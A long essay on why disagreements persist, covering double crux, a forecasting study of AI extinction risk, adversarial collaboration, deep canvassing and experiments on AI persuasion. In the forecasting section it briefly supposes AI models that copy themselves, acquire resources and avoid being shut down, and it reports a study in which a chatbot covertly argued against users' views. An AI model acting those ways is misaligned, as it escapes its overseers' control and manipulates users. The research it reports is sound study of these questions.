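CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because the two people now agree about what would follow from each answer. In *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, Sabien made this agreement the goal of the exercise. He also acknowledged that the method had "yet to receive formal study".

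The procedure suits views that rest on one or two premises, and many views don't. CFAR mentions a person with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. No single answer could change that person's mind, because the pair would have to settle at least four questions against them. The opponent might also have eight reasons, none of them shared. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* extends the idea to cruxes made of several propositions joined by "and" or "or", which describes such people better but doesn't make their questions easier to settle.

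The odds rule shows the same problem in a milder form. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a policy and knows ten independent facts, each 1.5 times as probable if the policy is good as if it is bad. They will be 98.3% confident that it is good. If one fact turns out to be false and they drop it, they will still be 97.5% confident. Each fact adds to their confidence, but none is a crux. A's presumption against regulation, built from 90 failures, is an extreme case of this.

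Sometimes many reasons depend on one assumption that nobody has mentioned. If all of A's cases came from a newspaper that reports only failures, learning this would undermine them all. Such a crux is worth looking for, but people tend to overlook it because they take it for granted. When there isn't one, the two people can each name the considerations that most affect their confidence, discuss those in order of importance, and expect their views to shift by only a few percentage points.

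### The tournament that persuaded hardly anyone

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The two groups worked together, and the institute rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Neither group had persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

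One explanation was that the participants hadn't argued enough. Alexander suggested this on Astral Codex Ten, noting that many of them were new to the arguments about AI and had a dozen other subjects to discuss. If he was right, they hadn't yet reached the generators of their disagreement. The institute's follow-up study tested this explanation and three others.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an eight-week study run in April and May 2023. The study team recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists), who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10%. Half the sceptics spent at least 80 hours on the project, and the median in the concerned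 group was 31 hours.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

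The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, median | Concerned, median |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% |
| End | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. The arguments accounted for little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that spring. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts without talking to a sceptic.

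### Whether they had understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four hypotheses about the source of the disagreement. The first was that the two sides had not engaged properly or did not understand each other.

At the end, the researchers asked everybody for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger was theoretical. Concerned participants gave much the same list for the sceptics' case. The sceptics likewise knew that their opponents thought AI was improving unusually fast, nobody knew how to give it safe goals, and competition would make companies careless.

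The summaries had one noticeable flaw. Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that a leading argument for concern was precaution, the idea that society should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. Most concerned participants did not think the outcome was unlikely, so they needed that argument less.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the first hypothesis in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without grasping why others find them persuasive, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned. Still, ignorance of the arguments probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since half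 the sceptics had spent at least 80 hours on them.

### Looking for a crux that would resolve by 2030

The second hypothesis was that the two sides expected different things in the near future. If so, they could wait a few years and see who was right. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four more elaborate questions. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about existential catastrophe if it happened.

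In a perfect double crux, the two sides would disagree about whether something will happen but agree on what they would conclude either way. The report gives an invented example. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI made the economy grow explosively by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first thinks such growth has a 1% chance and the second thinks it has a 44% chance. Once they knew in 2030 whether it had happened, they would almost entirely agree.

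Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative each question was by comparing it with an oracle that could say for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. None of the real questions came close to being as informative as the oracle. The median participant's best question was worth about 5% as much as the oracle in the concerned group and about 10% in the sceptical group.

They give an example of what 5% means. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered yes. If the answer is yes, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it is no, it rises to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

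0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The concerned participant therefore has a one-in-five chance of becoming much less worried by 2030 and a four-in-five chance of becoming slightly more worried. For a sceptic at 1%, the equivalent question would raise the forecast to 3.4% if the answer was yes and lower it to 0.4% if it was no. Even if the sceptic got the alarming answer and the concerned participant got the reassuring one, their forecasts would still differ, at 3.4% and 6.2%. In the most likely case, they would be at 0.4% and 29.7%, further apart than when they started.

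By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their mind much. If they saw more than a 10% chance that their forecast would rise above 1%, their average future forecast would already be higher than 0.1%.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could make plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it a 1% chance.

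The researchers illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the answer is yes, they will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it is no, Yael will relax a little. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance of yes and calculated that the gap would shrink, on average, by about 1.2 points out of 22.7. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale; a plain weighted average of the last two gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain, and the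 rest would disappear mainly because nothing alarming had happened.

The answers to some questions would widen the gap. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 32%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to their estimates. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each side would follow its own experts, much as Ann discounts Beth's moral judgement.

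They also disagreed about how to interpret some evidence. Asked what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants said they would be more worried about AI, eight said less and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both camps were split on this question, so such growth wouldn't settle which camp had been right.

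The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that other people may be able to think of better cruxes. The participants also judged each question separately, so nobody knows how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Someone whose view rests on many small considerations might keep it after any one of these surprises but change it after ten.

### Agreement over a thousand years

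The third hypothesis was that the two sides had different expectations about the more distant future. They were closer on this than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the human population falling by half, and a severe drop in how people rate their own lives. The table gives each group's median forecast of the chance that at least one of them would happen.

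| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up because the median forecast in each row can come from a different person. The concerned expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over a thousand years. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, picks out the sceptics' long-term worry as one of the study's most thought-provoking results.

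The agreement is real, but it comes from changing the question to include less extreme disasters and a longer period. For an existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's median forecast is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it is less than five times as high, at 35% against 7.6%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from counting less extreme disasters. The longer period then brought the forecasts to 40% and 30%.

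The disagreement may also matter less than it seems for what people should do now. Several sceptics thought their own forecasts were alarming, and one said that a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. However, someone who expects trouble after 2200 rather than by 2045 can leave most of the work to later generations.

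### Two starting points

The fourth hypothesis was that the two sides had different worldviews, and it comes closest to Alexander's idea of a generator. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that events rarely follow anyone's theory. The concerned reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that something would wipe out a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

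A participant called Teshi described how this affected the calculations. Sceptics listed the things that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to happen for humanity to survive. Suppose there are five steps on either list and each has a 50% chance. The first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%:

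0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

Neither calculation is reliable, because the steps aren't independent and there may be other routes to the same result. But each person can do the sums correctly and confirm their original view, because they chose which outcome needs explaining before they started. The two sides also differed over how far to trust arguments with many steps, which Alexander learned to treat with caution from reading cranks.

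Rosenberg and colleagues found these differences by reading what participants wrote, and said that a proper analysis was beyond the scope of the study. They did not measure participants' worldviews beforehand, so they can't say whether those worldviews produced the forecasts. Concerned participants mostly came through Open Philanthropy and the community around it, while most of the sceptics had become known through forecasting tournaments. Each group could have learned both its conclusions and its habits of argument from colleagues, as the party supporters in earlier experiments learned their positions. Each side would most readily follow its own experts, which is consistent with either explanation. The researchers thought participants would mainly treat a colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they couldn't rule out deference.

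### How much 22 people can show

The researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how people with moderate views would have reacted. They also chose people who seemed likely to cooperate, which should have made agreement easier. Only the sceptics had to do extra reading and attend question sessions. The concerned might have changed their views more if they had received equal instruction in the sceptics' thinking. The study had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same eight weeks without discussion, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news.

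Participants' forecasts of their own future views are the weakest part of the study. The researchers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, the second of which kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median forecast was that such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent an hour on a slightly clarified version, it was that the disasters would lower the risk to 17%, perhaps because the disasters would frighten governments into acting. The concerned participants didn't expect new policies to change their forecasts much, but three of them later lowered their forecasts because of the political reaction to GPT-4. If people can't predict how they will respond to evidence, 1.2 points is only a rough guide to how far the METR question would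 bring the two sides together.

In December 2025, *Risk Analysis* published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), with a subtitle about exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### What has happened to the forecasts

Some of the forecasts can now be checked, and AI has mostly progressed faster than either side expected. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for school students, in 2035, while the median expert predicted 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

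The institute then checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated how well AI would do on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. On the full set of resolved questions, which also covered other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had little relation to how likely they thought extinction was.

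This counts against the sceptics' argument that powerful AI would take longer to arrive than specialists thought. It has little bearing on whether such an AI would want to harm anyone or whether people could stop it, and the sceptics had doubts about those steps too.

At least one of the 2030 cruxes also appears to have resolved. Participants had estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was solved with AI in November 2026. The median sceptic had put the chance at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%, so the sceptics had been more optimistic about AI's mathematical ability.

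But hardly any of the participants had expected this major AI achievement to change their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe much. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% with the achievement and 0.10% without it. The median concerned participant put it at 20% with the achievement and about 24% without it.

The METR question still seems to be open. In October 2026 METR published a review of a claim by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that as of July 2026 its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It is unclear whether any of the 22 participants have changed their forecasts since 2023.

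### A bet on the Olympiad

Two people who are both worried about AI had also disagreed about the Olympiad. Yudkowsky, who expects AI's abilities to jump suddenly, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects fast but more continuous progress, spent part of late 2021 looking for predictions on which they differed. This was surprisingly hard, because they agreed about most of what would happen before the very end. One of the few predictions they settled on was whether an AI would be able to win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%.

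Yudkowsky won, but he had given the event only about twice the probability Christiano had, so the result favors his view by only about two to one. By the odds rule, someone who gave Yudkowsky's picture of AI a 10% chance against Christiano's should now give it 18%, and someone at 50% should go to 67%. Both men had thought the event unlikely, so it was a surprise for Yudkowsky too.

Christiano had said in advance that a win by 2025 might take him from about a 30% chance of a sudden takeoff in AI to about 50%, which is close to what a ratio of two to one requires. The bet couldn't settle the question, but it was more useful than most arguments about worldviews because he had committed himself to a size of update before he knew the answer. He couldn't decide afterwards that the Olympiad had never been important. Ten independent bets like this, all won by the same person, would favour that person's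 view by about a thousand to one, but it would be hard to find ten.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did. They wrote that their goal was to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition. They see long delays between inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to change how they work, so they expect AI's effects to spread over decades, giving people time to keep control of it. They don't find "superintelligence" a helpful idea for predicting these effects.

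Alexander is on the other side of this dispute. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, in which AI takes over AI research and leaves humans far behind within a few years. He later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI is a profoundly abnormal technology.

The two sides can disagree without disputing the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but used it for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They concluded that adoption was shallow, as it had been in the early years of other technologies. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly can accept both figures and be more impressed that 40% of adults had used it within about two years. Alexander also argued that people were already using AI in areas such as medicine, where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected caution to slow adoption.

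A December 2025 analysis of podcast arguments traced the wider dispute to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than different moral values. This fits the 2023 study, in which both sides badly wanted humanity to survive, and resembles Sowell's claim that clashes between visions come from beliefs about how the world works. If the analysis is right, events will show who was mistaken about AI, unlike in the dispute about *w*, the weight of a gun owner's self-defence. Adoption is the easiest part to check. The two sides could agree now on how to measure the share of working hours that involves AI, and each could predict that share for 2030. The podcast evidence is limited, though, because guests on a technical programme have more reason to talk about causes than about their values. The two sides may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

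### Scientists who test their disagreements together

*Adversarial collaboration* is a more demanding way to bring opponents together. Scientists with conflicting theories jointly design a study, agree in advance on what each theory predicts, and publish the result together, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. The study of whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals was one example. Scientists ought to change each other's minds more easily than forecasters arguing about 2100, who have no experiment to run.

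In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects answered. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to put in either group.

The complicated answers were often the most informative. One respondent said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." One scientist said the studies had shown when the opponent's intuition held and when their own did. Another team found that one of its own analytical decisions partly explained why the two sides' results contradicted each other. In such cases the opponents ended with a better question than they started with, which is roughly what double crux aims for.

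Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own. People who reported a change of views said either that both sides had moved by a similar amount or that the other side had moved towards them, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. These accounts can't all be right, and Isch and colleagues suggest that people may go on interpreting results in their own favour even after agreeing on the test. They also note that winners may have been more willing to answer the survey. An arbiter of several projects offered a kinder explanation, that nobody had completely changed their mind because no result had justified it. In the arbiter's experience, both sides had usually been exaggerating.

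The respondents still valued the work. Most said it was harder than an ordinary project but produced better results, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Serious personal conflict was rare.

These respondents were the people most likely to approve of adversarial collaboration, since all their projects had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Isch and colleagues also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs. The 2023 study avoided this problem by recording each forecast at the start and at the end. Clark and Tetlock are prominent advocates of adversarial collaboration, and some of the projects in the survey were their own.

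Scientists who suspect their theory would fail a fair test have a good reason not to take part, so the method may miss the disputes it could settle most easily. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting someone who has worked with the theory's main defenders but has less at stake. They also recommend that each side write down its beliefs, and how each possible result would change them, before anyone collects data. Christiano did this for one question about the Olympiad, and the 22 forecasters did it for 37 questions about AI. The forecasters' answers showed in advance that most of those questions would not bring their views closer together.

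## What shifts a generator, and how people cooperate without shifting it

The forecasters and scientists who worked with their opponents mostly kept their views. Alexander expected this of people who have reached a generator, but on Slate Star Codex he suggested that they share the situations that gave them their generators, and he thought good art could sometimes help. He also conjectured that a long run of cases might gradually weaken a generator. Researchers have run several experiments close to the first suggestion. The second is much harder to test, because people like A and B would need hundreds of shared cases for their views to come close.

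### Telling the story behind a view

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 859 Americans to imagine two political opponents, one who relied on statistics and one who relied on personal experience. Participants expected to have more respect for the opponent who relied on statistics.

The opposite happened when people read an actual example. In one study, 177 people read about a man who disagreed with them about taxes, coal or guns. He held his view either because of facts he had read or because of something that had happened to him, such as losing his job to new coal regulations. Readers respected the man with the experience more, by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average reader of the personal version gave him more respect than about 65% of those who read the factual version.

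In another study, 153 people in public places in North Carolina talked about guns with a research assistant who posed as a passer-by and took the opposite side, using either memorised experiences or memorised facts. Coders who didn't know which version they were hearing judged that people treated the assistant with more respect when the assistant shared experiences. The result also held for opinion pieces from The New York Times (0.54 standard deviations) and, more weakly, in a representative sample of 1,565 Americans who read real stories and real statistics about guns (about 0.3). In 137 television interviews, hosts treated guests who relied on experiences as more rational, but the overall effect on respect was not significant.

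Kubin and colleagues also report a pooled effect of 1.86 standard deviations. That is hard to reconcile with their individual studies, where the difference ranged from roughly 0.3 to 1, so the individual results are a safer guide.

People most respected opponents whose experience involved harm, such as using a gun to protect their family from an intruder, and gave less respect to those who had taken a firearm safety course. An experience unrelated to the issue, such as a bankruptcy, did no better than facts. Kubin and colleagues think experiences work because people find them hard to doubt. In a study of 508 people, participants doubted facts most when an opponent offered them on a moral question. They could suspect an opponent's statistics, much as B suspected the agency's reports, but they were less ready to deny that something had happened to the person telling them.

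These studies measured how much people respected an opponent, how rational they found them, and how willing they were to talk to them. Kubin and colleagues deliberately did not study persuasion. The results therefore suggest that sharing experiences helps people see each other as reasonable, which is Alexander's test for having reached a generator, but they don't show that it brings people's views closer.

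One person's story is also weak evidence about a policy, but it can show people like A and B where a presumption came from. If B describes watching poisonings fall after a safety rule, A learns that B's cases come from public health, an area A may never have seen. This helps A decide how far to trust B's tally.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Campaigners have used stories to change opinions as well as to gain respect. In "deep canvassing", a canvasser visits a voter at home, asks for their views without judging them, and the two exchange stories about relevant experiences.

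Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested one such campaign in Miami. Canvassers asked voters to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to relate it to what transgender people go through. The 501 people who came to the door had been randomly assigned either this conversation, which took about ten minutes, or one about recycling. Those who had the first conversation felt more warmly towards transgender people, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least three months. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

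The result was important partly because in 2015 *Science* had retracted a paper on similar canvassing, after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague reported irregularities in its data.

The Miami experiment couldn't show which part of the conversation had worked. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) addressed this with a larger experiment on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, in Tennessee and two parts of California. Canvassers had one of three conversations with each of 2,374 voters. The full version included arguments, corrections of common misconceptions, and an exchange of stories, mainly about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. The shorter version left out the stories, and the third conversation was on an unrelated topic.

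The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation made people more favourable to immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect was still there about four and a half months later. This is a small change. The average person who had the full conversation was more favourable than only about 53% of those who talked about something else. On average, people strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey after the full conversation, compared with 29% in the comparison group. The full conversation was also longer (11 minutes against 5), but Kalla and Broockman found no sign in another experiment that length itself helped.

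In that other experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, a video of other people's stories worked as well as an exchange that also included the voter's and canvasser's own stories (0.08 in both cases). Conversations by phone had half the effect. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated three ways of using stories and attributed the effect to "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

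Stories can therefore change some people's opinions slightly for months, at least about a group they may know little about. But the canvassing differed from what Alexander suggested. The canvassers came to persuade, and nobody measured whether hearing the voters' stories changed the canvassers' minds. Most of the voters had probably never surveyed the evidence on immigration, so they had more room to change their minds than two opponents who know the evidence well.

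### Beliefs that seemed immune to evidence

Conspiracy theories should be a harder case, because a believer can treat evidence against a plot as part of the plot. The likelihood ratio in the odds rule is then close to 1 for that person, as it is for the creationist who thinks God could have made a young Earth look old.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because the evidence was too general. They had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that could respond to each person's own reasons. Among 2,190 believers, confidence in the theory fell by about 20% and was still that much lower two months later. Confidence also fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

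A fall of 20% takes someone who was 80% sure of the theory to 64%. Their odds drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, so they have treated the conversation as 2.25-to-1 evidence against the theory. A typical participant would still have thought the theory more likely true than false, but people whose beliefs were immune to evidence would not have moved at all.

People may have listened because the speaker was a machine, with no party and no reason to look down on them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. All of them talked to an AI, but only some were told so, while the others were told they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by about 5. The label made no significant difference. Only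 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected it did not change the result.

The speaker's perceived motives do seem to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when those people thought it was politically biased. B has the same problem with the agency. Counter-evidence has to come from a source the listener doesn't already suspect, and an AI with no obvious side can provide it on some subjects. It is less likely to help when people think AI companies have taken a side in the dispute.

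### How long persuasion lasts

By 2026, AI could persuade people better than almost any human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

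| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching from the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who opposed the policy at first, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI.

The AI seemed to win by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people who said they had relied on stories, shared values or listening persuaded no better than people who had relied on facts.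 This is in tension with the deep canvassing results, but these persuaders chose their own approach instead of being assigned one at random, and they exchanged text messages with strangers instead of talking in person on a doorstep.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

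Formal debate may be a particularly bad way to change minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 900 people a side on a political or social question and had them debate another person or GPT-4. In most versions of the experiment, people ended up closer to the side they had defended. The exception was when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, and even then its advantage over human debaters was not statistically clear on the topics where opinions were strongest.

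All these experiments put people in a conversation with someone who was trying to change their mind, which rarely happens in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a more natural setting. They recruited 3,160 Americans to use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's chatbot began quietly arguing against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their mind.

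Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points, but Velez and colleagues measured that effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as fast as the effects in Britain, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months.

The covert treatment was too weak to test Alexander's idea that small pushes add up. Four in ten people in that group never encountered the argument, and the average person encountered it only two or three times. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject encountered it more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is also much weaker than watching a regulation succeed. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that hints alone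 gradually change an outlook, but it provides little evidence about the effects of experience.

### Whether the generator moved

An experimenter who changes someone's opinion of basic income has not necessarily changed how that person thinks about government. Suppose A counts 10 successes among 100 past regulations and so gives a new one a 10% chance of success, and a conversation then raises A's confidence in it to 60%. If A adds it to the record as six-tenths of a success, the record becomes 10.6 successes in 101, and A's estimate for the next regulation rises from 10% to 10.5%. A survey about regulation in general would show a shift of half a point, compared with 50 points in a survey about this regulation.

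If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change. So a study of ordinary size that finds no effect on the generator can't rule out the small change Alexander imagined.

The best evidence of a change in a generator comes from the conspiracy experiments. Each conversation covered one theory, but belief in unrelated theories fell too. In an early version of their paper, Costello and colleagues took this to indicate "a general decrease in conspiratorial worldview", but in the published abstract they reported the fall without mentioning a worldview. The more cautious wording seems right, because someone who has just watched an AI refute one theory may hesitate to express confidence in another, at least to the same researchers, even if they are as inclined to see plots as before.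 PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz in which corrections worked better on the beliefs they directly addressed than on others, which suggests that any wider effect is usually modest.

The deep canvassing experiments can't settle whether a conversation shifts a generator, because they measured only people's views of the group discussed and the policies that affect it.

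A better study would measure the generator before any attempt at persuasion, with questions that don't mention the policies it is supposed to explain. The old scale of belief in a dangerous world shows the problem with questions that do. Several months after the conversation, the researchers would ask about issues that nobody had discussed but that the generator should affect. For someone like Connie, who tends to see intention behind events, they might describe a new accident and ask how likely it is that somebody planned it. They would also show people new evidence and measure how much their views changed, since a weaker presumption should give way more easily.

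The study would also have to distinguish a changed outlook from a general loss of confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that talking to an AI that argued against people's political views made them less sure of those views for up to 21 days. Someone who has become less sure of everything might seem to have a new outlook. The researchers could check for this by including questions whose answers can't be predicted from the generator, since only a general loss of confidence would change those answers.

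### Agreeing on what to do

Until such studies exist, it is safer to assume that most generators won't shift much. People can often cooperate anyway, because they need to agree only on what to do, not on why.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 Harvard Law Review article by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the most common way people cooperate without shifting a generator. They accept a particular result, or a fairly specific rule, without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, though one thinks humans have duties to animals, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes to find new medicines. Sunstein thought judges often work like this. Judges who disagree about what the right to free speech is for can still agree that the government may not ban a certain protest.

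He saw several advantages. People who can't agree on a theory can still live under common rules, and people who lose a case don't also have their deepest beliefs rejected. A famous example comes from the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the late 1940s. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

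Rawls wanted a more ambitious agreement than Sunstein's, one on basic principles of justice rather than particular cases. In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions and moral outlooks accept the same principles, each for reasons within their own outlook. One citizen may support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless to God, another because people should govern their own lives, and a third because the alternative has usually been war.

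Sometimes no measure is acceptable to both sides, but a pair of measures is. Suppose a law can pass only if supporters and opponents of gun control both accept it. Each side scores two proposals by how much it would gain or lose:

| | Supporters of gun control | Opponents of gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on private gun sales | +8 | −3 |
| Permits to carry a gun that are valid in every state | −3 | +8 |
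| Both together | +5 | +5 |

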